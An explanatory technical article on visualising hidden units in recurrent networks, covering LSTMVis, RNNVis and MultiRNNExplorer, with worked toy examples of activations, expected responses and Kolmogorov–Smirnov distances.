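# Visualising hidden units in recurrent networks and comparing models by their unit clusters

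## What is a hidden unit, and what do these tools record from it?

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a weather station. It processes one element at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each entry in the list is a hidden unit. Everything the network retains from earlier elements must pass through this list, although one common design, the LSTM, adds a second list. The units get their roles from training, which adjusts the network's weights to improve its outputs, and not from anyone assigning them a meaning.

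Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built on a 1986 proposal by Jordan. He fed the hidden units' activations back to them at the next step, which gave the network a memory. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained a network of Elman's design on strings from a small artificial grammar. They grouped similar hidden patterns and found that the patterns encoded the path the string had taken through the grammar so far.

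Later networks have hundreds or thousands of units, too many to read one by one, so researchers built visual tools for them. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) plots the units' values as lines above the text. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced RNNVis, which sorts units and words into clusters. *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced MultiRNNExplorer for models of air pollution in Hong Kong. It does something similar with measurements instead of words. All these tools start from numbers read out of a trained network, but not all from the same numbers, and the difference affects what an expert may conclude from the picture.

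When the first two tools appeared, recurrent networks were a standard choice for text. Most large language models are now transformers, which access earlier words directly instead of compressing them into one list carried from word to word. Recurrent networks are still used for forecasting, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain activity. Some newer language models, including state-space models, again carry a fixed-size state from word to word, because the computation per step then does not grow with the length of the text.

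### Two steps by hand

The plain recurrent network has a single update rule. Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, coded as numbers, and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that step. Then

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t).$$

The matrix $V$ holds the weights from the input to the units, and $W$ holds the weights from the units at the previous step to the units at the current step. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The same $W$ and $V$ apply at every step.

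Take a network with two units and a language with two words, A (coded as 1) and B (coded as 0). Let the weights be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 receives half its own previous value, minus the previous value of unit 2 (the first row of $W$). Unit 2 receives the previous value of unit 1 (the second row). Both units start at zero.

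The network first reads A. There is no previous state, so unit 1 becomes tanh(1) = 0.76 and unit 2 becomes tanh(0.5) = 0.46. It then reads B, whose code is 0, so the new values depend only on the previous ones. Unit 1 becomes tanh(0.5 × 0.76 − 0.46) = −0.08, and unit 2 becomes tanh(0.76) = 0.64. The state after the second word therefore still depends on the first.

In a language model, the output is a prediction of the next word. The model multiplies the hidden state by another weight matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the toy network, suppose the score of A is twice the value of unit 1, and the score of B is the value of unit 2. After reading A, the network gives A a probability of 0.74 and B 0.26. After reading B as well, it gives A 0.31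 and B 0.69. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used the same scheme with characters instead of words, and their model of *War and Peace* chose among 87 characters.

Perplexity measures how good such predictions are. It is the exponential of the average loss per word, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

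$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)\right).$$

Suppose the text is A, B, B. The toy network gave the second word a probability of 0.26 and the third 0.69, so its perplexity is 2.37. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over $k$ words has a perplexity of exactly $k$, so the toy network does slightly worse than an even guess between two words, as might be expected with untrained weights. Perplexities on real text are larger because the vocabularies are larger. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, Ming and colleagues measured a test perplexity of 119.9 for a plain recurrent network with two layers of 600 units. Karpathy and colleagues report the average loss per character without exponentiating it, so their numbers are not directly comparable with a perplexity per word.

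### LSTMs and GRUs

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a design meant to deal with the vanishing. It keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, next to the hidden state, and controls both through gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. Leaving out constant terms, as Karpathy and colleagues do, and writing $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function (which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, one step is

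$$\begin{aligned}
i &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t), \quad & f &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t),\\
o &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t), & g &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + V_g x_t),\\
c_t &= f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, & h_t &= o \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $g$ is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. For example, if a unit's cell state is 2, with $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$, $g = 0.8$ and $o = 0.1$, its new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2, and its new hidden value is 0.1 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.10. A recording of the hidden state alone would make this unit look almost inactive, even though its cell state is large.

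The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler alternative with two gates and no separate cell state:

$$\begin{aligned}
r &= \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + V_r x_t), \quad & z &= \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + V_z x_t),\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h (r \odot h_{t-1}) + V_h x_t), & h_t &= (1-z) \odot h_{t-1} + z \odot \tilde h_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z$ sets how far the unit moves towards that candidate. With $z = 0.1$, a unit at 0.8 whose candidate is −0.5 moves only to 0.67. (The appendix to the RNNVis paper prints both designs a little differently. Its LSTM has no tanh around the cell state in the last line, and its reset gate multiplies the input instead of the old hidden state. These may be simplifications in print, but an LSTM that really lacked that tanh would have hidden values with no fixed limit.)

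Counting units is a poor way to match models of different designs. When the input vector has as many entries as the hidden state, an LSTM layer has four times as many weights as a plain layer with the same number of units, and a GRU layer has three times as many. Ming and colleagues gave their LSTM, GRU and plain network 600 units per layer. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 93.5, against 119.9 for the plain network, partly because it was larger. Size can't explain the whole difference, since the GRU had nearly as many weights as the LSTM but reached only 116.4. Karpathy and colleagues matched the number of weights instead, and the LSTM and GRU still clearly beat the plain network.

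A plain recurrent network or a GRU has one obvious vector to record, but an LSTM has both a hidden state and a cell state. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by tanh of the cell state, which maps its unbounded values to between −1 and 1. RNNVis also uses the cell state for LSTMs, on the grounds that it holds the long-term memory and that the hidden state is computed from it. LSTMVis can show either vector or the gates. Strobelt and colleagues found the cell states easier to work with, though they call all of these "hidden states". MultiRNNExplorer plots each unit's output on a scale from −1 to 1. The "units" in two published pictures may therefore be entries of different vectors, even when both pictures show an LSTM.

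### What a recording contains

A researcher runs a trained model over a data set with its weights held fixed and saves the chosen vector after every step. This produces a table for each layer, with one row per unit and one column per time step. For LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues trained their models in separate software and exported the states to files. The tool reads only these files, so it works with any system that produces a vector per time step. They describe data sets of more than a million steps as typical. At a million steps, the table for a layer of 650 units, the size of their model of English newspaper text, holds about 650 million numbers.

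The table depends on the data as well as the model. For example, a unit whose value changes only at quotation marks would have a flat row for a text without any. Because the tools record these values without altering the model, the table can show that a unit's value correlates with a feature of the text, but not that the model's predictions rely on the unit.

Here is the complete recording of the two-unit network, with the change from the step before added on the right.

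| | Value after A | Value after B | Change on reading A | Change on reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.76 | −0.08 | +0.76 | −0.84 |
| Unit 2 | 0.46 | 0.64 | +0.46 | +0.18 |

The values are activations, and the changes in them are responses. The unit with the largest activation may not have the largest response. After B, unit 2 has by far the larger activation, so a display that highlights high values would pick it out. But unit 1 is the one that reacted to B, dropping by 0.84 to near zero. Karpathy and colleagues and LSTMVis both display activations, which suit questions such as whether a unit stays high throughout a quotation. RNNVis uses responses to work out how a unit relates to a word.

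The same word can change a hidden unit by different amounts in different contexts. In the toy network, B changes unit 1 by −0.84 when it follows A, but leaves both units at zero when it is the first word. RNNVis therefore averages the change over every occurrence of a word.

"Response" has yet another meaning in MultiRNNExplorer. Shen and colleagues use a unit's activations without subtracting those of the previous step, and group them by whether some measurement, such as the concentration of a pollutant, was low, middling or high at the time. They then measure how far the distribution of activations in each group differs from the distribution over all the data. A unit responds to the pollutant in this sense if its activations are distributed differently when the pollutant is high. Such a unit may hardly change from one hour to the next, in which case it would count as unresponsive by the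 RNNVis measure.

### Why unit 5 has no counterpart

The number on each row of the table identifies that row only within its own model, so row 5 of one model does not correspond to row 5 of another.

The two-unit network shows why. Exchange its units and let every weight follow its unit. The former unit 2 now comes first, and the weights become

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

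while the score of A is now twice the value of the second unit and the score of B is the value of the first. On reading A the state becomes (0.46, 0.76), and on reading B it becomes (0.64, −0.08). These are the old values in the other order. The scores, the probabilities and the perplexity are the same as before to the last decimal.

The order of the hidden units doesn't matter because each unit enters every later calculation as one term of a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains this for an ordinary hidden layer without recurrence. In a recurrent layer the units feed back into themselves, so the rows and columns of $W$ must be reordered in the same way, as Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024) explain in *Universal Neural Functionals*. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber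 (2024) note in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* that the invariance extends to LSTMs, provided that a unit's gates and cell state move with it. A layer of 600 units has 600 factorial orderings, a number with more than 1,400 digits, and all of them give the same model for all practical purposes.

Training does not favour any one ordering of the units. Karpathy and colleagues drew all their starting weights at random from the same narrow range, −0.08 to 0.08, so no unit number is assigned a particular job in advance. If one trained network has a unit that tracks quotation marks at position 5, a second network may have one at position 212, may spread the tracking over many units, or may not track them at all. The swap shows only that we cannot determine which from the unit numbers. Strobelt and colleagues abandoned an early design that drew the recording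 as a heat map with units in neighbouring rows, partly because it emphasised an order that the model does not use.

A unit's sign is as arbitrary as its number, a further symmetry that Herrmann and colleagues mention in passing. If we reverse the sign of every weight into and out of unit 1 in the toy network, its recorded values become −0.76 and 0.08, but the predictions don't change. (The unit's weight to itself is reversed twice, so it stays at 0.5.) Two networks can therefore behave identically even if a unit is high inside quotations in one and low inside them in the other. Matching units across the networks requires comparing what they respond to and allowing for a reversed sign.

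## What can be seen by watching one unit over a sequence?

The simplest way to read a recording is to set a single row, which holds the values of one unit, beside the input text. Karpathy and colleagues did this in 2015 with LSTMs that predict text character by character. A year later, LSTMVis drew all the units of a layer at once and added a search for other passages in which the same units are active. Both approaches revealed units that follow a recognisable feature of the input, though in models of text such units were a small minority.

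### Colouring text by one cell

Karpathy and colleagues trained their models on two texts: *War and Peace*, which is about 3.3 million characters of almost pure English, and the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is about 6.2 million characters. The usual datasets for character-level models mix ordinary language with markup, and they wanted one text with little formal structure and one with a great deal. Code is convenient because many of its features are exact. For example, a character is either inside a comment or not, and the symbol that determines this may be much earlier in the text.

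Each picture shows one cell, meaning one entry of the cell state, by colouring each character of a passage according to tanh of the cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. The tanh compresses large values, so 3 becomes 0.995 and 6 becomes 0.99999. A cell whose value kept rising from 3 would therefore look constant in the picture.

Several cells tracked recognisable features of the text. One counted line length, starting each line at a high value and falling slowly with every character until the next newline. Another turned on inside quotations. In the model of the Linux code, some cells turned on inside comments and strings, or inside the condition after an "if", and one cell's value grew with the depth of indentation. Weights that make a cell track quotation marks are easy to write by hand, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had shown on real text that ordinary training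 would produce them.

The quotation cell also stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training traced each prediction error back through at most the previous 100. Training therefore could not directly teach the cell to link quotation marks further apart than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible, since "stay on until the closing mark" is the same rule at any length, but they did not test it.

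The paper shows a handful of these cells and gives no count of how many there are. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% of the cells in models of this kind had learned something interpretable, and he could not make sense of what a large portion of them did. So the pictures are a selection of the best cases. Each picture also covers only a short passage, and a cell that matches the quotation marks in one paragraph may match them less closely in the next.

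A separate experiment makes the line-length cell more believable. Karpathy and colleagues compared their best LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from statistics about what tends to follow the previous 20. On the Linux code, the LSTM had its largest advantage on brackets and whitespace. On *War and Peace*, it had a distinct advantage on the newline, which comes about every 70 characters and so depends on text further back than the 20-gram model can use. The LSTM must track its position in the line somewhere, and the line-length cell is an obvious candidate. However, other cells may carry the same information, and only an ablation could show whether the model's predictions depend on this one.

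Closing braces show roughly how far the LSTM's memory reaches. Braces mark blocks of code, and a closing brace may come tens or hundreds of characters after the opening one. When the gap was 20 characters or less, the LSTM did only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Its advantage grew for gaps of up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. A quotation cell can hold its state for 230 characters, but its task is different. Blocks of code nest inside one another, so a cell that is only on or off can't keep track of them.

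Some limits of a model's memory don't show up in pictures of its cells, because no cell corresponds to them. Karpathy and colleagues noticed that if the LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" when the name first appeared, it almost always failed on the same letters when the name came up again later in the sentence, despite having just read it.

### How long the gates let a cell remember

Colouring requires someone to pick the cell, but Karpathy and colleagues also used the gates to compute a statistic that covers every cell. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They measured how much of the test text each gate was left-saturated for and how much it was right-saturated for, then plotted each gate using those two fractions as coordinates. A gate that is nearly always open appears in one corner of the plot, one that is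 nearly always shut appears in another, and one that usually has intermediate values appears near the origin.

The forget gates are the most informative, because they set how much of the old cell state survives each step. Many were often right-saturated, and a few almost always were. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with those few gates as nearly perfect integrators, meaning that they add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. No forget gate was consistently shut, so every cell kept some of its earlier state on at least some steps. No output gate was always open or always shut, so each cell was visible in the hidden state only some of the time.

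A threshold of 0.9 is a loose test for long memory. If the input gate adds nothing, a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 retains 35% of its value after 10 characters and practically nothing after 230. To retain 79% over 230 characters, the gate has to stay at 0.999, unless the cell also gains value through the input gate. A gate of 0.97 would reduce a cell to about 12% of its starting value over a line of 70 characters, much like the line-length cell. Other mechanisms could produce a similar decline, and the paper does not examine how the actual cell does it.

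In the higher layers of the LSTMs, the gates were often close to fully open or fully shut, while in the first layer most of them took intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and could not explain it. In the first layer of a GRU, the reset gates were almost never fully open and the update gates were rarely shut, which suggests that this layer hardly used its previous state. If that is right, first-layer units mostly reflect the character that the model has just read, and units with a long memory are more likely to be in higher layers. The saturation plots show how long a cell could hold information, but not what information it holds.

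### LSTMVis: from a phrase to a set of units

With coloured text, the researcher picks a cell and looks for a feature of the text that might explain its activations. In LSTMVis, the user picks a phrase, and the tool finds the units that were active throughout it.

The main display is a line plot. The words run along the horizontal axis, and each unit is a line whose height at a word is the unit's value there. A layer of 650 units gives 650 overlapping lines, which are hard to read until the user filters them. The user first marks a range of words, such as "a little prince" in Strobelt and colleagues' example, and then sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" at a word if its value is at least $\ell$, and the tool selects the units that are on at every word in the range. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the number of selected units. Finally, the user can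 require the units to be "off" at the word just before the range, the word just after it, or both. This removes units that were high anyway and leaves those that switched on for the phrase.

The result is a set of units, $S_1$. The user's hypothesis might be that these units mark noun phrases, and to examine it the tool looks for other passages where the same units are on. For a candidate passage running from step $a$ to step $b$, it collects the units that are on throughout:

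$$S_2 = \{\, c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\},$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at step $t$. It ranks the candidates by the number of units that the two sets share, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. If two candidates tie, the one with the smaller union $|S_1 \cup S_2|$ comes first, and since the shared part is equal, this is the one with fewer extra units. Any remaining ties go by length. If the user asked for units that were off before the phrase, the same condition applies to the candidates. The tool then displays the 50 best matches as rows of words. Next to them, a heat map gives the number of shared units at each word, and further heat maps can show annotations such as parts of speech. Scoring every possible passage would take too long, so the tool considers only those where some minimum number of the selected units are above the threshold.

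This example applies the rule to six units, with a threshold of 0.3. The selected phrase and the two candidates, P and Q, are each two words long.

| Unit | Selected phrase | Passage P | Passage Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.9, −0.8 | −0.9, −0.7 | 0.1, 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.5 |
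| 6 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.1 |

In the selected phrase, units 1, 2 and 5 are on at both words. Unit 3 starts high but drops below the threshold at the second word, so it doesn't count. Units 1, 2, 5 and 6 are on throughout passage P, and units 1, 2 and 5 are on throughout passage Q. Both passages share three units with the selection, but P has one extra, so Q ranks first.

This result is odd because P resembles the selected phrase far more closely than Q does. If we treat the twelve values in each column as a point, the straight-line distance from the selected phrase is 0.61 for P and 1.73 for Q. P ranks lower because its value for unit 6 is slightly above the threshold. The rule also ignores that unit 4 is strongly negative in both P and the selected phrase but close to zero in Q, because it counts both −0.9 and 0.1 as "off".

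A unit can carry information with a strongly negative value as well as a strongly positive one, because its sign is arbitrary. Suppose we reverse the sign of unit 4, as we did with unit 1 of the two-unit network. It now has the values 0.9 and 0.8 in the selected phrase and is on in both the selection and P, but still off in Q. P now shares four units with the selection and Q shares three, so P moves to the top of the list of matches, even though the model behaves exactly as before. On average, we would expect a threshold on positive values to miss about half of the units that carry information by being far from zero. To find the rest, one could export the values with their signs reversed and search again.

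Using one threshold for all units is also a problem for cell states, because they have no fixed limits. At a threshold of 0.3, a unit that varies between 0 and 0.2 is never on and a unit that varies between 2 and 5 is never off, however closely they follow the text.

### What the searches turned up

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language with a known structure. Its strings contain parentheses, nested up to four deep, and digits that give the current depth, so a 4 can only appear inside four open parentheses. They trained a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer to predict the next symbol. Even without filtering, the lines in the plot moved mostly at the parentheses. When they selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, several units were on, and the search matched other stretches of various lengths at depth four. This confirms that the search works when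 there is a pattern to find, but it is weaker evidence about how networks develop such units by themselves, because the digits require the model to track the depth at every step.

Their example with real text used a two-layer LSTM with 650 units, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank. They selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" and required the units to turn off after it. All the matches they show are also noun phrases, which begin with different words. A selection starting at "has invited" matched the beginnings of verb phrases. The model was trained without grammatical labels. The labels came from a separate annotated data set, and the tool used them only to colour the matches.

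The results from two selections could be due to luck, so Strobelt and colleagues ran a check outside the tool. For every multi-word phrase in the annotated part of the Treebank, they recorded which units were on, then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the resulting patterns. PCA finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, so that a flat plot can show their main differences. The noun phrases and the verb phrases formed separate groups. This is stronger evidence than the matches because it covers all the phrases rather than a hand-picked few. It doesn't establish what the units respond to, because noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, and units that respond only to particular kinds of word might separate them as well. The result also concerns patterns across the whole set of units, so it does not identify any single unit as the one for noun phrases.

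Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and found single units that turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. They show three of these units, including one for the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. Each stayed on through variants of its progression that differed in length. Such units may have been easier to find here than in newspaper text because songs repeat a small number of progressions, so a unit that tracks one is often useful to the model.

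In the genomics example, a researcher had trained a partly recurrent, partly convolutional network to predict where proteins bind to DNA, using a sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs. He noticed in the plots that one layer was using very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. He could see both problems without interpreting any single unit, since a layer full of flat lines is a reason to revise the design whatever the remaining lines mean. This use depends less on interpreting units than any other in the paper.

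In text and biological data, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning. The exceptions were units for quotes, brackets and commas, much the same features that Karpathy and colleagues had found in character-level models. Strobelt and colleagues report that the line plot becomes hard to analyse as a whole above about 500 units, and their own newspaper model is larger than that. They tried to reduce the number of lines automatically, by pruning units or combining them into fewer dimensions, but gave this up because the results lost their connection to the data and became harder to interpret. Overviews of the whole data set also did little to reveal patterns.

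They also write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis such as the one about noun phrases. This is because the user picks a phrase, adjusts the threshold until a manageable set of units remains, and reads the matches with an idea already in mind. The user can vary both the threshold and the on/off pattern, and after trying enough settings will probably find one where the matches seem to fit the idea. Testing the hypothesis takes a follow-up like the PCA check, on phrases that the user didn't choose.

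### Later tools

Some later tools moved away from single units. The LSTMVis team built one for machine translation, *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018). The translation system has an encoder, which turns each word of the source sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which produces the translation. For any of these vectors, the tool retrieves the 20 closest ones from the training data. It compares whole vectors, so the order and signs of the units don't affect the result, and the user doesn't have to set a threshold.

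Their worked example is a German sentence about streets getting dark, which the model translated without the word "dark". The nearest neighbours of the encoder's vector for "dunkel" (dark) were mostly similar uses of the same word, so the encoder seemed to work. The neighbours of the decoder's vectors also pointed to "dark". The error came from the last stage, where the system keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations. It had given "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark" and discarded "dark" too early. When the analyst forced the system to use "dark", the rest of the sentence came out correctly. Here the user changes something and observes the effect, which LSTMVis does not allow, but the change is to the choice of a word rather than the value of a hidden unit.

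*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) is designed for doctors and medical researchers, who want to know why a model predicts heart failure for a patient and have little use for a plot of its hidden units. It therefore uses a modified model, which weights the patient's visits and combines them so that the prediction score breaks down into contributions from single diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions. The user can also edit the record, for example by adding a visit, and see how the score changes. The method works only for models built this way, whereas LSTMVis can take a recording from any existing recurrent network.

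In more recent displays of hidden states, what can be seen depends heavily on what is plotted. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) includes a heat map of all 64 hidden units of an LSTM over a sequence of mechanical loads, with values averaged over the whole test set. Averaging shows what the simulations have in common, but a unit that goes high in half of them and low in the other half would look inactive. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) presents a tool for Mamba, a type of state-space model, applied to images. It plots one point for each image and block of the network, based on how strongly parts of the image influence one another, so it doesn't show single units. *NeuroViz* (2026) animates individual neurons during training, but only in networks without recurrence. Its developers list recurrent networks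 as future work.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough recent attempt to label the parts of a recurrent network one by one, and they did it by hand, without a new tool. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels. Each channel is a grid with one value for each square of the board, so it contains many hidden units that do the same job in different places. The researchers inspected every channel and labelled 75 of them, but could not interpret the other 21. In 59 of the labelled channels, a high value on a square indicated the direction in which a box or the player would later move from there.

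A success rate of 78% is far above Karpathy's 5%, and much of the gap probably comes from the material. A channel in this network can be laid over the board, where a planned route appears as a line of high values leading to a target. A unit in a language model has only one value per word, so the viewer has to guess which of the text's many properties it might follow. Taufeeque and colleagues also counted the channels they failed to label, so their figure shows roughly how much of the network was left unexplained, which a selection of good examples would not. They then tested the labels by ablation.

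## How is a unit's usual response to an input calculated?

A user of LSTMVis looks at the units in one passage at a time. RNNVis and MultiRNNExplorer instead calculate one number for each pair of a unit and an input, which measures how the unit usually responds to that input across a whole data set. Both tools cluster the units using a table of these numbers, so a response that isn't reflected in the table can't affect the clusters. The two tools need different calculations because their inputs differ. RNNVis can average a unit's response over every occurrence of a word such as "though", but an exact pollutant concentration in MultiRNNExplorer's data may never occur twice.

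### The average change at a word

Ming and colleagues justify measuring the change in a unit at each word with a calculation that they take from Murdoch and Szlam. Write $u_i$ for the row of weights that gives output $i$ its score, which softmax exponentiates. The hidden state starts at zero, so its final value $h_T$ is the sum of all the changes along the way. The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives

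$$\exp(u_i^\top h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(u_i^\top (h_t - h_{t-1})\big).$$

Each word multiplies the exponentiated score by one factor. In the two-unit network, the score of A is twice the value of unit 1. Reading A raises unit 1 by 0.76, which multiplies the exponentiated score by exp(1.52), or 4.59. Reading B then lowers unit 1 by 0.84, which multiplies the exponentiated score by 0.185. The product of the two factors is 0.85.

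If the word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times in the data, the expected response of unit $j$ to it is the average change over those occurrences:

$$\hat s_j(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} (h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j}).$$

RNNVis explains a unit by listing the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative. The user chooses how many to list. In an LSTM with 200 cells per layer, for example, cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

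Here is the calculation for the two-unit network on the text A, B, B, A, B.

| | A | B | B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of unit 1 | 0.76 | −0.08 | −0.59 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Change in unit 1 | +0.76 | −0.84 | −0.51 | +1.25 | −0.26 |
| Value of unit 2 | 0.46 | 0.64 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.58 |
| Change in unit 2 | +0.46 | +0.18 | −0.72 | −0.01 | +0.67 |

Unit 1 has an expected response of about +1.0 to A and −0.54 to B. For unit 2 the figures are +0.23 and +0.04.

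Unit 1's response of −0.54 to B comes entirely from what the network does with its previous state, because B has the code 0 and adds nothing to the update. The negative value is therefore not evidence that B pushes the unit down. A unit's changes also add up to its final value minus its starting value, so over a long text its rises and falls must almost balance. A unit that rises sharply at some words has to fall at others, whether or not those words cause the fall.

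For an LSTM, RNNVis averages the changes in the cell state, which holds the long-term memory, rather than the hidden state. The unit in the earlier LSTM example has a cell state of 2.2 and an output gate of 0.1. If the next word opened the gate to 0.9 but left the cell state unchanged, the hidden value would rise from 0.10 to 0.88. A measure based on the hidden state would count this as a large response, but RNNVis would record none because the cell state is the same.

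Using the cell state has two drawbacks. First, the output depends on the hidden state, so the product formula above doesn't hold for changes in the cell state, and an LSTM cell's expected response is no longer tied to the model's predictions in that way. Second, cell states have no fixed limits, so a cell that ranges from −5 to 5 will tend to have larger responses than one that ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, even if the output weights make the latter more important.

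### When the changes cancel

Unit 2 of the toy network shows a more serious problem. B changed it by +0.18, −0.72 and +0.67. These changes nearly cancel when averaged, so its expected response to B is only +0.04, which wrongly suggests that B has little effect on it.

This can happen to units that are otherwise easy to interpret. Suppose a text uses the same straight mark to open and to close a quotation, and a unit sits at 0.8 inside quotations and at 0 outside them. The unit rises by 0.8 at each opening mark and falls by 0.8 at each closing mark. Half of the marks are of each kind, so the expected response is

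$$\tfrac12 (+0.8) + \tfrac12 (-0.8) = 0.$$

The unit's response to the words inside the quotation is also zero, because its value doesn't change there. The unit is easy to recognise in coloured text, but in the table of expected responses it appears to respond to nothing.

Averaging the size of each change without its sign would give 0.8 and solve the problem for this unit, but would no longer separate words that raise a unit from words that lower it. RNNVis keeps the signed average and shows the spread in a separate view. For an LSTM with 600 cells in its last layer, Ming and colleagues plotted the changes in every cell at "he", "she" and "for", with bands for the middle 50% and the middle 82% of occurrences. The plots for "he" and "she" looked alike, while the plot for "for" looked very different. For the quotation unit, the bands would run from −0.8 to +0.8 around an average of zero, so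 a user who looked at the right word and unit would notice the problem. However, the word lists and clusters depend only on the averages.

Ming and colleagues found a word whose effect depended on context. They trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in the opposite order. At "though", one group of units moved much further towards negative sentiment in the first sentence than in the second. This makes sense because "though" after praise usually introduces a complaint. A unit's expected response to "though" combines both cases into one number.

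The average response is also less reliable for rare words. Ming and colleagues estimated the responses for their language models from the test set alone, where many words occur only a few times. If a unit's changes at a word have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.025 over 400 independent occurrences, but 0.25 over four. Since RNNVis ranks words by the size of the average, rare words can reach the top of a unit's list by chance.

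### Comparing distributions of values

Shen and colleagues needed to measure how hidden units respond to hourly readings of pollution and weather around Hong Kong. Each input, or feature, is one kind of reading from one area, such as the concentration of nitrogen dioxide 10 km to the east. They considered changing a feature artificially and recording how the hidden units changed, but rejected this as slow and unsuitable for correlated features. Correlated features are probably a problem because changing one while holding the others fixed produces combinations that never occur in practice.

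The method feeds the test sequences to the network and pools the unit's values across all sequences and time steps. It then divides these values into three groups according to the feature's value at the same time step: below the feature's 25th percentile, between the 25th and the 75th, and above the 75th. If the unit is unrelated to the feature, its values should have much the same distribution in each group as in the pool.

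To measure the difference, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a set of values $S$, let $F_S(x)$ be the fraction of the values that are at most $x$. This is the cumulative curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. The distance between two sets is the largest vertical gap between their curves:

$$D(S_1, S_2) = \max_x |F_{S_1}(x) - F_{S_2}(x)|.$$

Any distance below a significance cut-off becomes zero. The largest of the three remaining distances is the unit's response to the feature.

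Suppose we have eight hours of data. In the two hours with the lowest PM2.5 (fine particles in the air), the unit's values are −0.6 and −0.4. In the four middle hours they are −0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and in the two highest hours 0.6 and 0.8. At $x$ = 0.3, the curve for the highest hours is still at 0, while the curve for all eight hours has reached 6/8, so the distance is 0.75. For the lowest hours, the largest gap is at −0.4, where the curves are at 1 and 3/8, a distance of 0.625. The middle hours give only 0.25. The response is therefore 0.75, provided that it passes the cut-off. (With eight values it wouldn't, but it easily would with eight thousand values distributed in the same way.)

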